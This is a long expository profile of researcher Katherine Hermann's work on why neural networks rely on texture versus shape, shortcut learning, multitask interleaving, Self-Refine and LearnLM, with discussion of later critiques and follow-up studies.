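# Katherine Hermann: From Stanford Doctoral Work to Research at Google DeepMind

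## Education, career and main collaborators

Katherine L. Hermann is a researcher who works across psychology and machine learning. Hermann earned a doctorate in psychology from Stanford University in 2022, then joined Google, and has published since late 2023 from Google DeepMind, the company's AI research laboratory. Training data usually offer a neural network several clues, any of which would lead to the right answer. Most of Hermann's papers are about which of these clues the network learns to use, and why.

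A program that names the animal in a photograph could recognize a cat by its outline or its fur. Each of these is a feature, meaning a property of the input that a model can use to produce its output, and in almost any ordinary photograph of a cat both indicate the same answer. Much of Hermann's work on such problems concerns the convolutional neural network (CNN), an image-processing network that applies the same small learned filters across the whole picture. These networks are usually trained on ImageNet, a large set of labelled photographs. Researchers use the word representation for the pattern of activity that a picture produces in a network or a brain. A network's representation can carry information about both fur and outline even when its answer depends only on fur.

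An ordinary test would not expose a network that has learned to recognize cats only by their fur. The test photographs are new to the network, but they come from the same source as the training photographs, so nearly every cat has fur and the network scores well. Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* that a hairless cat's wrinkled skin looks more like an elephant's. A network that relies on texture may well misclassify such a cat. Researchers call this kind of unfamiliar test data "out-of-distribution". Two networks with the same score on familiar pictures can behave completely differently on unfamiliar ones, so it matters what each has learned as well as how often it is right.

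### From Stanford to Google

Hermann's thesis for Stanford's Department of Psychology, *Understanding feature use divergences between human and machine vision* (2022), is about why CNNs rely on texture where people rely on shape. The supervisor was James McClelland, a psychologist who helped to establish neural networks as models of human thought in the 1980s. Kalanit Grill-Spector, who studies the human visual cortex, and Daniel Yamins, who uses deep networks as models of the visual system, sat on the committee. Hermann has continued to compare machines with people since the thesis.

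Hermann worked with Google researchers before finishing the doctorate. *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks* (Hermann, Chen and Kornblith, 2019), which traces the bias mainly to the training images, gives Hermann's affiliation as Stanford. Both co-authors worked at Google Research in Toronto. By March 2023 Hermann was also at Google, and *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) gives the affiliation as "Google Research, Brain Team". In April 2023 Google merged that team with DeepMind, its London-based laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. Hermann's Google DeepMind affiliation on the shortcut paper that October therefore probably reflects the merger rather than a change of job.

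Hermann was still at Google DeepMind in May 2024, as one of the five organizers of Re-Align (2024), a conference workshop on comparing the representations of artificial and biological systems. The latest dated evidence is a July 2025 paper, *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025), which lists Hermann and three co-authors at Google DeepMind. The paper is now well over a year old, so it doesn't show where Hermann works today. It examines what scientists can and cannot infer from the representations in brains and AI models. This is a different topic from Hermann's early work on how networks classify pictures, but both are concerned with features.

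### Lampinen, Kornblith and Mozer

Of the three co-authors who recur in Hermann's papers, Andrew Lampinen appears most often. Lampinen also holds a Stanford doctorate, in cognitive psychology, and has an earlier background in mathematics, physics and machine learning. ML Anthology's publication list, *Hermann, Katherine*, includes five papers they co-authored, and the July 2025 paper is a sixth. They wrote the first, *What Shapes Feature Representations?* (2020), without other co-authors. The later papers cover human similarity judgments as a training signal (2023), the complexity of the features that vision models rely on (2024), biases in learned representations (2024 and 2025), and representational alignment, the degree to which two systems' internal representations agree (2025).

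Lampinen seems to have since moved from DeepMind to Anthropic. The programme of Stanford's *CS25*, a lecture course on transformer models, lists Anthropic as Lampinen's affiliation for a talk on May 7, 2026. Lampinen's personal page still lists a position as staff research scientist at DeepMind, but the page is undated, so the programme is better evidence.

Simon Kornblith, a machine-learning researcher, co-wrote three papers with Hermann: the texture paper, the 2023 paper on human similarity judgments and the 2025 survey of representational alignment. He left Google before Lampinen did. The list of invited speakers at Re-Align gives his affiliation as Anthropic in May 2024.

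Hermann's three papers with Michael Mozer draw on the psychology of learning and memory. Two study what happens to a network when its training data arrive in a meaningful order, and the third is the shortcut paper. Mozer and Hermann were both in the Brain team in 2023. A 2024 follow-up to the work on data order, *Human-like Learning in Temporally Structured Environments* by Jones, Scott and Mozer, lists Mozer's affiliation as Google DeepMind.

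### Learning from data ordered in time

In a short commentary of March 2023, *For Human-Like Models, Train on Human-Like Tasks*, Hermann, Nayebi and colleagues answered critics who doubt that deep networks are good models of human vision because the networks fail to reproduce many results from psychology. They argued that the comparison is not yet fair, and hypothesised that training the networks on more human-like tasks first might lead to more human-like behaviour and representations. One obvious difference between ordinary training and human learning is the order of examples. Engineers normally shuffle their training data so that each example is a random draw, whereas people do one thing for a while, get interrupted, do something else, and come back. In the same year, Hermann and Mozer wrote two papers about order in time with five others. Hermann is listed fifth on both, so they are team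 projects rather than Hermann's own programme.

The more experimental of the two is *Multitask Learning Via Interleaving* (Mayo, Scott and colleagues, 2023). Machine-learning researchers who study several tasks at once tend either to choose a task at random on every training step or to train a network on one task to mastery before moving on to the next. Mayo and colleagues studied schedules between these extremes. They took CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small pictures in ten classes, and randomly split the classes into two tasks, A and B, each of which required a choice among five classes. A single network learned both tasks, sharing everything except the final output layer, and a signal indicated which output to use.

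They varied the run length, ρ, which is the number of complete passes through one task's training pictures before switching to the other task. Each task always received 90 passes in total. With ρ = 3, the task changes every three passes. At the "mastery first" extreme, ρ = 90, the task changes only once, halfway through training. At the other extreme, it changes with every batch of 512 pictures. They repeated each simulation 30 times with different starting weights and splits of the classes.

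The network forgot much of A while it trained on B, and it forgot more when training on B lasted longer, as the literature would have predicted. Less predictably, it relearned A much faster than it had first learned it, and relearning sped up with each return to the task. Hermann Ebbinghaus found the same thing in the 1880s by memorising lists of syllables, which he forgot overnight but relearned in less time each day. Psychologists call this relearning savings. Some trace of A evidently survives training on B, although there was a decent argument that networks would not show savings, since that training overwrites the weights that held A.

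The researchers asked their colleagues whether a network trained alternately on tasks A and B would ever master both, or whether each task would keep undoing the other. Their colleagues split about evenly. The network learned both tasks, though it needed more than twice the training that either would have taken alone. When training switched only once, from A to B, performance on A collapsed. Mayo and colleagues attribute the result to how the tasks change the network's connections. Both tasks push some connections in the same direction, some connections matter to only one task, and the tasks push others in opposite directions. Over many alternations, the first two groups grow stronger, while the third cannot contribute to either task. The network ends up keeping its knowledge of A and B separate without being instructed to do so.

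The field treats "catastrophic forgetting" as a basic defect of neural networks. They note that people forget catastrophically too, and that people overcome this by returning repeatedly to the same material. They conclude that if networks benefit in the same way, some of the effort to prevent forgetting may be aimed at a problem that the usual training schedule creates. The experiment supports this within limits, since it used only two tasks, alternated them on a fixed timetable, and the network was always given the current task's identity. They also do not present it as a model of human data. They compare the drop in accuracy after each switch with the difficulty people have switching tasks, but the two occur on very different timescales. The experiment also had a practical result. Many training methods use momentum, which carries part of the previous adjustments over into the next one.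 After a switch, those adjustments belong to the wrong task, and resetting momentum at that point reliably improved accuracy over the course of training.

*Learning in Temporally Structured Environments* (Jones, Scott and colleagues, 2023) approaches the same problem theoretically. An ordinary network has roughly one learning rate, so it either learns fast and overwrites old knowledge or learns slowly and lags behind every change. Jones and colleagues write each weight as a sum, w = w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ, in which every part has its own learning rate and decay rate. The fast parts adapt to current conditions and then fade, while the slow parts retain what stays true. They prove that several earlier, more complicated schemes with multiple timescales are the same method in different notation. In the same analysis, they derive momentum as a fast weight with a negative learning rate, a strange but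 apparently correct way to think about it.

In the second half of the paper, Jones and colleagues conclude that such a learner would be the right one for a world with 1/f noise, a pattern of fluctuation common in natural data streams. In this pattern, slow changes are large, fast changes are small, and events far apart in time remain correlated. They model the noise as a sum of random processes, each with its own timescale. They can then track all the processes at once with a Kalman filter, a classical algorithm that updates its estimates of hidden quantities with each noisy observation. The full calculation is computationally demanding, so they derive an approximation that can replace the standard optimizer in any architecture and whose memory use grows only in proportion to the size of the network. On prediction tasks, the full version clearly outperformed ordinary online training and two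 rules of thumb that favour recent data, and the approximation did nearly as well. However, the test tasks were built to contain 1/f noise, which favoured the method.

Hermann is not credited on the 2024 follow-up, but the line of work continues. In a January 2026 talk, *Inductive bias for temporal structure in humans and AI*, Jones reported that networks with this assumption built in show human-like forgetting curves and the spacing effect, in which memory depends on the intervals between repetitions.

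### Self-Refine

Self-Refine is probably the best-known paper Hermann has co-written outside the study of vision, and one of the least typical. She is thirteenth of sixteen authors, most of whom worked at Carnegie Mellon University and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence. In the method, a language model writes an answer, is prompted to criticize it, and is then prompted to improve it using that criticism. The cycle repeats until a stopping signal appears or it reaches a limit, which was four rounds in the experiments. The prompt for each new attempt also includes all the earlier drafts and comments, so that the model can refer to its past mistakes. The method requires no retraining, only three prompts with a few worked examples each.

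Madaan and colleagues tried this on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4, the leading OpenAI models of the time, and report an average gain of about 20 percentage points over a single attempt. That average combines objective measures with preference scores. With GPT-4, the share of programs that the model managed to speed up rose from 27.3% to 36.0%. The largest gain, in dialogue, was from 25.4 to 74.6, but those are preference scores. The two figures add up to 100 for every model, as the shares of a head-to-head vote would, so the 49-point gain appears to be a margin of victory rather than a rise in accuracy. GPT-4 also judged some of these comparisons, and its verdicts correlated with those of people at 71% for dialogue and 82% for rewriting a text with the opposite sentiment.

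Much of the improvement comes from the criticism itself. On the sentiment task, ChatGPT scored 43.2 with specific comments, 31.2 with vague ones and zero with none. The method failed in mathematics, where gains were between 0 and 0.2 points, because the models could not find their own errors. ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good in 94% of cases. When an outside source indicated that an answer was wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points. These figures are for 2023 models and do not show the limits of current ones. The general approach has lasted, and *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) lists Self-Refine among the methods that improve a model's output by using more computation when it answers, without further training.

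### LearnLM

Google's LearnLM project aimed to make the company's Gemini models better at teaching. The project's first report, *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues, 2024), lists Hermann eighth among more than seventy authors, without the title of technical, research or workstream lead. The report does not describe each author's work, so Hermann's own contribution is unknown.

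The paper addresses a problem with chatbots, which are trained to be helpful and so give students homework answers that a good tutor would hold back. Jurenka and colleagues held workshops in Britain with 60 learners and 34 educators, interviewed students and teachers, and had team members play an AI tutor in chats with people learning to program. From this they drew principles such as asking questions and not giving solutions away too early. They then trained a version of Gemini 1.0 for one-to-one tutoring and built seven benchmarks to measure how well it taught. Educators preferred it to ordinary Gemini 1.0 with a tutoring prompt on most of the teaching qualities they rated. The comparison was fair because the baseline was the same model with good instructions, but educators did not prefer the tutoring version on every quality.

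The team's second report, *LearnLM* (December 2024), described a new approach. The team judged good teaching too difficult to define because it varies so much between ages, subjects and cultures, so they trained the model to follow whatever teaching instructions a developer supplies. Hermann is not listed as a contributor to that report or to its May 2025 successor.

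## Doctoral research on shape and texture in human and machine vision

When a photograph shows both the outline and the fur of a cat, a correct answer doesn't show which one a network used. In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, Geirhos, Rubisch and colleagues (2018) therefore made pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another. They used style transfer, a technique that repaints one picture with the surface patterns of another, to produce 1,280 images, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks then sorted the images into 16 everyday categories. CNNs had done much worse than people on simpler tests with silhouettes and line drawings, but CNNs tend to do badly on any picture that looks very different from their training photographs, so the failure might have had little to do with shape.

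Each person saw an image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a noise pattern meant to cut short further visual processing. Of people's answers that matched either the shape or the texture, 95.9% matched the shape. For ResNet-50, a standard CNN with 50 layers, the figure was 22.1%, and for three other networks it was between 17.2% and 42.9%. Geirhos and colleagues then retrained ResNet-50 on a version of ImageNet repainted in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, which raised its figure to 81%. A CNN can evidently classify by shape if texture is useless during training. But people don't learn to see from repainted photographs, and the result didn't explain why ordinary training produces a bias toward texture.

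### Tracing the bias to the training data

In their 2020 paper on texture bias, Hermann and colleagues first tested whether shape is harder than texture for CNNs to learn. They trained ResNet-50 and AlexNet, an older and shallower CNN, on images with conflicting shape and texture, once with the shapes as the correct answers and once with the textures. If the design of a CNN favours texture, the networks should need fewer examples or less training to learn the textures.

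The cleanest of their three image sets used Navon figures, which come from 1970s psychology and show a large letter made up of small copies of another letter. The large letter stands for shape and the small ones for texture. Since both are letters and differ only in size, a perfect learner would learn to identify either equally well. Both networks learned the large letter at least as accurately as the small ones, and AlexNet did so with less data and less training. As a control, Hermann and colleagues trained a network that processes only patches 17 pixels wide and ignores how they are arranged. It learned texture better than shape, which suggests that the ordinary networks had used more than local detail to learn the shapes.

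They concluded that the cause probably lay in ImageNet training, and went looking for it by changing one aspect of that training at a time. After each change they tested the network on the images from Geirhos and colleagues and calculated its shape bias:

shape bias = shape matches ÷ (shape matches + texture matches)

The standard ResNet-50 chose the shape's category for 11.7% of the images and the texture's category for 48.4%. Its shape bias is therefore 11.7 ÷ (11.7 + 48.4), or 19.5%, and a network below 50% counts as texture-biased. The formula excludes the 39.9% of images for which the network chose neither category.

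Cropping was part of the problem. Engineers usually train these networks on random crops, which can cover as little as 8% of a photograph. Hermann and colleagues suspected that such crops often cut off parts of an object's outline while leaving plenty of texture, such as fur. Training on central crops instead raised the shape bias of all four networks they tested. For ResNet-50, it rose from 19.5% to 28.4%, although accuracy on ImageNet fell from 76.6% to 70.7%.

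They also tried other kinds of data augmentation, reasoning that people see objects in far more varied light than in ImageNet's mostly well-lit photographs. Adding noise to half of the training images had the largest effect of any single alteration, producing a shape bias of 30.7%. Rotating images by quarter turns had almost no effect. Combining the useful alterations increased shape bias further, as the table shows.

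| Training of ResNet-50 (each row adds to the one above) | Shape matches | Texture matches | Shape bias | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, with random crops | 11.7% | 48.4% | 19.5% | 76.6% |
| Colour distortion | 15.3% | 44.2% | 25.8% | 76.9% |
| Blur | 17.2% | 38.8% | 30.7% | 76.8% |
| Noise | 20.1% | 35.5% | 36.1% | 75.9% |
| Crops of at least 64% of the picture | 29.1% | 30.7% | 48.7% | 73.5% |
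| Alterations applied with 75% probability, up from 50% | 33.3% | 27.1% | 55.2% | 72.0% |
| Three times as much training | 38.3% | 23.3% | 62.2% | 71.1% |

The last network classifies mostly by shape without having trained on any repainted images, but its ImageNet accuracy is 5.5 points lower. Colour distortion and blur did not reduce that accuracy. The larger crops reduced it the most, though they also did the most to increase the network's reliance on shape. Accuracy on hand-drawn sketches of ImageNet's categories rose from 22.4% to 30.5% over the whole sequence, but it had already reached 29.8% before the larger crops were added, so someone who only wants a network that copes with sketches could get nearly all of the gain without them.

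ImageNet's labels may also have led networks to rely on texture, because the set includes many breeds of dog, which have similar outlines and different coats. Hermann and colleagues therefore tested networks that had learned from pictures without labels. Learning to work out how far a picture had been rotated raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 21.9% to 32.3%, while another task lowered it to 14.4%. SimCLR, a method in which the network learns to match differently altered copies of the same picture, reached 37.0%, but an ordinary network trained with labels and the same alterations reached 40.4%. The alterations seem to have mattered more than the task.

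Architecture also affected shape bias, but no architecture made a network favor shape over texture. Among 16 strong ImageNet networks, the more accurate ones tended to have a higher shape bias (a correlation of 0.66). Three networks designed to resemble the primate visual system had shape biases between 14.9% and 36.7%, no better than the rest. Replacing convolution with attention, which lets a network weigh different positions according to their content, gave a shape bias of 20.2%, compared with 23.2% for the matching CNN.

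A network that labels a cat-shaped image with elephant texture "elephant" may still represent the cat's shape. To test this, Hermann and colleagues froze trained networks and fitted simple linear classifiers to identify shape or texture from their internal activity. In AlexNet's last convolutional layer, accuracy was 77.9% for shape and 65.6% for texture, compared with 6.25% for guessing. In ResNet-50, it was 66.2% for shape and 80.9% for texture, which is still a lot of shape information for a network that rarely classifies images by shape. In both networks, shape was harder to decode in the layers closest to the output.

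### People who see an image only briefly

A CNN of this kind passes each image through its layers once, while a person with time to look can go back over it. In the doctoral thesis, Hermann argued that existing studies had tested people under conditions unlike those a CNN faces, and ran experiments that showed people images only briefly to make the comparison fairer. People still favoured shape, but texture played a larger part than earlier studies had reported. Hermann proposed the results as a new benchmark for how human-like a model's shape bias is, which would make the 95.9% from 2018 too high a target.

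A second reason to distrust that number is that people have trouble making out the textures. In one of the 2018 experiments, participants were told to answer by texture. Hermann and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that these participants were right only 14.2% of the time, not far above chance. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*, asked 88 people to identify shapes and textures in the same set of images. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, their answers scored 0.73 for shape and 0.29 for texture. Some of the human preference for shape in these images may just reflect people's difficulty identifying the textures.

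### The case for human-like training

Deep networks are widely regarded as the best current models of human vision, partly because they recognize objects about as well as people do and their representations match brain activity better than those of rival models. Bowers and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, disputed this view because the networks fail to account for findings from psychology, and texture bias is an obvious example of this failure. Hermann's 2023 commentary on human-like tasks, written with Aran Nayebi, Sjoerd van Steenkiste and Matt Jones, was one of 29 that the journal published alongside the article.

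The 2020 results fit the call by Hermann and colleagues for more human-like training, since ResNet-50 went from texture-biased to shape-biased without a change to its architecture. The commentary cites work on simulated homes and interactive 3D environments, which suggests training in which a model moves around and handles objects as well as looking at photographs.

In their response to the commentaries, Bowers and colleagues agreed that training on tasks and data closer to human experience is an important direction for research, but how much it would fix remains in dispute. Hermann and colleagues offered a hypothesis that a short commentary could not test. Also, if every failure can be attributed to insufficiently human-like training, it is hard to say what result would count against the networks. The argument needs specific predictions about which task will remove which failure, like those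 the 2020 paper made about cropping and lighting.

### Later disputes over texture bias

Seven years after the original experiment, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) rejected its conclusion in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*. They objected that style transfer spreads the texture over the background as well as the object, so texture fills a disproportionate share of the image, and that it also carries over colours and pieces of outline. They also pointed out that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed silhouettes, which may have biased them towards shape.

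Burgert and colleagues instead weakened one feature at a time in ordinary photographs and measured how much accuracy survived. To weaken shape, they cut each picture into a grid and shuffled the pieces. To weaken texture, they used a filter that smooths surfaces and largely preserves edges. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy after smoothing and 83% after a 3×3 shuffle, but only 28% after a 6×6 shuffle. Twenty human participants kept 76% after the 6×6 shuffle and over 96% in the other two conditions. The researchers conclude that CNNs depend mainly on local shape, meaning the parts of an object, and have no inherent texture bias.

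This contradicts the earlier result less than the title implies. Images with conflicting shape and texture test which feature a network follows, while suppression tests which one it needs most when the two agree. A network could easily follow texture in a conflict and still need shape for ordinary photographs.

*Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) shows that the suppression test has a weakness of its own. The fall in accuracy depends both on how much the network relies on a feature and on how badly the alteration damages the picture, and there is no reason to think that shuffling and smoothing do equal damage. To estimate the damage separately, Jiang and colleagues use a fixed set of hand-designed image measurements to calculate J, the ratio of the spread between categories to the spread within them. The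 damage is then 1 − J(altered) ÷ J(original), which is zero if the categories remain as distinct as before. When they compared blurring with warping at similar levels of damage, all five CNNs they tested lost more accuracy to blurring. By this test, CNNs rely more on texture after all. The result is not decisive, because blurring also softens outlines, and because they both matched the damage and replaced shuffling with warping, so either change could explain the different result.

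Kim and colleagues got a third result using images that contain only a shape or only a texture, all from categories that people recognize easily. They scored how highly a network ranks the right label among all its possible labels. On a scale where 0.5 means no preference, ResNet-50's preference for texture was 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the older images, in which shape and texture conflict. Because the two features never compete within one of the new images, the new score reflects how well the network recognizes each feature alone.

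They also criticize the shape-bias formula, which gives the same score to a network with 8% shape matches and 2% texture matches as to one with 80% and 20%. *Quantifying the Quality of Shape and Texture Representations*, a conference abstract, reports an extreme case in which an untrained AlexNet with random weights has a shape bias of 46.6%, more than twice that of the trained ResNet-50 in the 2020 paper. The 2020 augmentation results hold up reasonably well against this objection. Shape matches rose by 26.6 points over the sequence, so the network did get better at recognizing shapes, although a fall of 25.1 points in texture matches accounts for much of the change in shape bias.

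The claim that training data strongly affect which features a CNN uses has held up best, because even the critics' results support it. A modern training recipe raised the share of accuracy that Burgert and colleagues' ResNet-50 kept after the 6×6 shuffle from 28% to 62%. When they trained the same architecture on satellite images, it relied much more on texture, and when they trained it on medical images, it relied more on colour. Kim and colleagues found that training methods that distort texture increased the preference for shape on their new images too. But the claim that CNNs classify by texture is now safe only for images in which the features conflict.

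Whether data matter more than architecture is less settled. In *CNNs Don't See Shape*, a presentation of a position paper for the ICML conference, Kayyam (2026) argues that texture bias comes from convolution itself, which prioritises small neighbourhoods, and that more data or augmentation will not remove it. In Kayyam's experiment, networks learned to tell striped squares from dotted circles, so either shape or texture was enough to classify every training example correctly. When tested on images with the textures swapped, the networks classified by texture. The paper itself, *Position: Evidence and Implications of Texture Bias in Deep Neural Networks*, attributes most evidence of shape bias in CNNs to local fragments of outline, which would also explain the 6×6 result.

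Kayyam's finding is compatible with the Navon experiment. Hermann and colleagues showed that a CNN can learn shape when only shape gives the right answer, and Kayyam showed which feature it relies on when both do. Hermann's thesis also used synthetic data to study such redundant features. But Kayyam's finding is weak evidence against convolution in particular. A square and a circle in a picture 28 pixels wide may be harder to tell apart than stripes and dots, and the networks without convolution also did better with texture alone than with shape alone. Burgert and colleagues provide stronger evidence for the role of architecture. They found that two other CNN designs, EfficientNet and MobileNetV3, kept only 24% and 22% of their accuracy after the 6×6 shuffle, even though the pretrained versions they used had been trained with more modern methods than the standard ResNet-50.

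## Why neural networks rely on some features more than others

The experiments on texture bias showed that training data affect which features a CNN uses, but it is hard to find out why using ImageNet. A network might rely on fur because fur predicts the label better than other features or just because it is easier to extract, and nobody knows how predictive or how easy to extract each feature is across more than a million photographs. With synthetic data, the experimenter sets both properties and can change one while holding the other fixed.

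### What a network can decode before training

In *What shapes feature representations?* (2020), Hermann and Lampinen used three synthetic datasets. The first reused the Navon figures from the paper on texture bias. The second, Trifeature, has 100,000 images, each showing one of ten shapes in one of ten textures and one of ten colours. The third, Binary Features, contains strings of 32 ones and zeros instead of images, with an easy feature in one half of each string and a hard feature in the other. A single linear layer can extract the easy feature, but the hard one needs more than one layer because it depends on how the digits combine, and no digit is informative alone.

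They trained AlexNet and ResNet-50 to classify the images by one feature, such as colour, while the other features varied independently. They then used linear classifiers to decode features from each network's upper layers, as in the earlier work on texture. For comparison, they did the same with untrained networks, whose weights are random.

Networks with random weights already carried a lot of information about the features. Colour was perfectly decodable from AlexNet's last convolutional layer, shape less so, and texture least. On the Navon figures, decoding accuracy for both the large and the small letters was above 60% at that layer and about 25% in ResNet-50, compared with 4.3% for guessing. Training made the target feature easier to decode, unless it was already perfectly decodable, and made the other features harder to decode, though accuracy stayed above chance. The networks were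 therefore losing some of the information about irrelevant features as well as not using it.

Hermann and Lampinen then made pairs of features redundant, so that shape and colour, say, both always indicated the right label. After training, one feature was always much easier to decode than the other. The other feature was sometimes harder to decode than before training, even though it predicted the label perfectly. Colour was easier to decode than shape, and shape was easier than texture, which is the same order as in the untrained networks. ImageNet-trained CNNs instead favour texture over shape, so which of the two is easier to learn probably depends on the images.

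They used Binary Features to test whether a network would rely on an easy feature over a more reliable hard one. The hard feature matched the label 90% of the time, and they varied the easy feature's reliability between 50% and 100%. They trained a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a basic network of fully connected layers, on 256 examples. When the easy feature was 80% reliable, the network already relied on it more than on the hard one, even though the hard feature was more reliable. The easy feature was also fairly decodable from the last hidden layer when it was useless for the task, while the hard one was reliably decodable only when the network was using it. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports that simple features also take up more of a network's representation.

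### Predictivity and availability

Hermann and Lampinen had compared two fixed levels of difficulty. In the paper on shortcut learning, Hermann and colleagues could vary difficulty continuously. They distinguished a feature's predictivity, which is how reliably it indicates the correct label in the training data, from its availability, which is how easily a model can extract it. A shortcut feature is more available but less predictive than the core feature.

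Each of their training examples starts with a label, y, which is +1 or −1, and two numbers, z_s for the shortcut and z_c for the core feature. Each number comes from a bell curve centred on the positive side of zero for one label and on the negative side for the other. A feature's predictivity is the probability that its sign matches the label:

predictivity = Pr(y = sign(z))

The network never receives these two numbers directly. Its input is a list of 100 numbers, x, built as follows:

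x = α_s w_s z_s + α_c w_c z_c

Here w_s and w_c are random directions, and α_s and α_c set how strongly each feature appears in the input. Raising α_s makes the shortcut more available but adds no information about the label, because a classifier could cancel the change by giving the shortcut a smaller weight. They also varied availability by passing a feature through layers of random nonlinear transformations.

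After training, they tested each network on 900 combinations of z_s and z_c spread evenly over a grid. They measured how closely its decisions followed the sign of the shortcut and how closely they followed the sign of the core feature. The difference between the two is the network's reliance on the shortcut. Some reliance can be correct, since even a less predictive feature may carry extra information, so they subtracted the reliance of a statistically optimal classifier:

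shortcut bias = reliance of the model − reliance of the optimal classifier

A positive bias means that the network relies on the shortcut more than the statistics justify, though it may still rely more on the core feature.

In one case, the core feature was 90% predictive, while the shortcut was 85% predictive but amplified 64 times as much. The two features also had a correlation of 0.6 within each class, so the shortcut added little information beyond the core feature. With these settings, an optimal classifier gives the core feature (z_c) about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut (z_s), whatever the amplification. An eight-layer MLP trained on 3,200 examples had a shortcut bias of 0.53. When both features were 90% predictive, amplifying the shortcut more than the core feature was enough to produce a bias. Nesting the core feature more deeply than the shortcut had a similar effect.

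Deeper networks had a larger bias on the same data. Networks with nonlinear units, such as ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, also had a larger bias. Networks without such units can only compute weighted sums of their inputs, however many layers they have, and were relatively unbiased. A single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce a clear bias.

### The effect of more data

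Both papers used small training sets, and later work suggests that this matters. Kasetty, Nishikawa-Toomey and Sridhar (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat learning as a search for the shortest description of the training labels. This description consists of a rule and a list of what the rule gets wrong. A complex rule takes more bits to describe, but that number is fixed, while the bits it saves by making fewer errors add up with every example. In Hermann and Lampinen's test, a rule that is right 90% of the time saves about 0.25 bits per example over one that is right 80% of the time. Over 256 examples it saves about 65 bits, so the harder feature would be worth using only if it took less than 65 extra bits to describe. With ten times the data, the limit would be ten times higher. Kasetty and colleagues report that networks switched between features in the order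 their theory predicts. They also identify cases in which limiting the data helps, because it keeps a network from learning complex but unreliable features.

Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, applies the definitions of predictivity and availability to parity problems, in which the label depends on whether a hidden half of the digits in a string contains an odd number of ones. Longer strings make a feature less available. In one experiment, Paren kept one feature at eight digits and 85% predictivity and varied the length and predictivity of a second. With at least 80,000 training examples, both an MLP and a transformer, the architecture behind current language models, learned to use the more predictive feature in every case. For these tasks, at least, enough data could overcome a preference for the more available feature.

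Paren also combined five easy features, each 60% predictive, with one that was harder but perfectly predictive. With 8,000 examples, both the MLP and the transformer generally failed to use the perfect feature once it was ten digits or longer. With unlimited new examples, the MLP improved, but the transformer often did worse. Across the experiments, transformers performed better than MLPs with noisy features and worse with features that were hard to extract. However, the transformer had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so architecture may not explain the whole difference.

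### Object size and image backgrounds

Hermann and colleagues next tested the two features in images. Each image contained a circle and a square. The shortcut feature determined the circle's colour, and the core feature determined the square's. They made the shortcut more available by enlarging the circle. When the two features were equally predictive, the shortcut bias of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, rose with the circle's relative size. When the circle was amplified four times as much as the square, the network was biased towards the circle's colour even if it was less predictive than the square's. This could help explain why classifiers often rely on backgrounds, which usually fill more of a photograph than the object does.

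They tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, where the task is to tell waterbirds from landbirds. In training, the bird itself was 99% predictive of the label, and they varied how predictive the background was. As the background became more predictive, accuracy rose for birds on matching backgrounds and fell sharply for birds on mismatched ones. An optimal classifier's accuracy would have changed far less. Networks trained to predict the label "attractive" in photographs of celebrities similarly relied too much on whether the person was smiling.

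Hermann and colleagues infer from the gap that the background is more available than the bird. On its own, this inference is nearly circular, because it treats whatever predictivity fails to explain as availability. Their next experiment is better evidence because it changed the background directly. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of background and turning the background grey each made networks more accurate on mismatched images. Adding noise to the background and filtering out its fine detail also made networks rely more on the bird. The effects also appeared when the researchers kept an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 fixed and trained only a new output layer.

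### Whether the bias is inevitable

The paper uses the neural tangent kernel, a function that approximates how a very wide network learns, to explain why nonlinear networks are biased. The kernel takes two inputs and measures how much a training step on one would change the network's output for the other. In an extremely wide network, the kernel stays almost constant during training, so learning becomes a regression problem with an exact solution.

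Hermann and colleagues calculated how sensitive the learned function is to a change in each feature's amplification. In a linear network, the sensitivities to the two features, ζ₁ and ζ₂, are always equal in size. In a ReLU network they are equal for the first eight derivatives and differ at the ninth:

|ζ₁| − |ζ₂| = 5670 (a₁a₂μ₁μ₂)⁸ (a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²) ÷ (a₁²μ₁² + a₂²μ₂²)⁹

Here a is a feature's amplification, and μ is the distance of its class averages from zero, which increases with predictivity. Only the bracket with the minus sign can be negative, so the network is more sensitive to whichever feature has the larger product of a and μ. In the case above, μ is about 1.28 for the core feature and 1.04 for the shortcut. The formula therefore predicts greater sensitivity to the shortcut once its amplification exceeds about 1.24 times that of the core feature, far below the 64 times in the experiment.

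The theorem is too narrow to support the paper's conclusion that shortcut bias is "an inevitable consequence of nonlinear architectures". The proof covers only two-layer networks, assumes that the examples in each class barely vary, and replaces part of the exact ReLU kernel with a quadratic approximation. The assumption about variation is awkward because, with almost no spread within each class, both features are almost perfectly predictive, leaving little difference in predictiveness for availability to override. The formula also gives the direction of the bias but little information about its size. Since the first eight derivatives are equal, a small change in amplification would have almost the same effect for either feature.

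Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, call the assumption of small variation "somewhat risky" and show what happens without it. They analyse a linear network whose training data fall into clusters, most of which contain the shortcut. If the clusters' centres are at right angles to one another, the weight on cluster k has size:

π_k‖μ_k‖ ÷ (V + π_k‖μ_k‖²)

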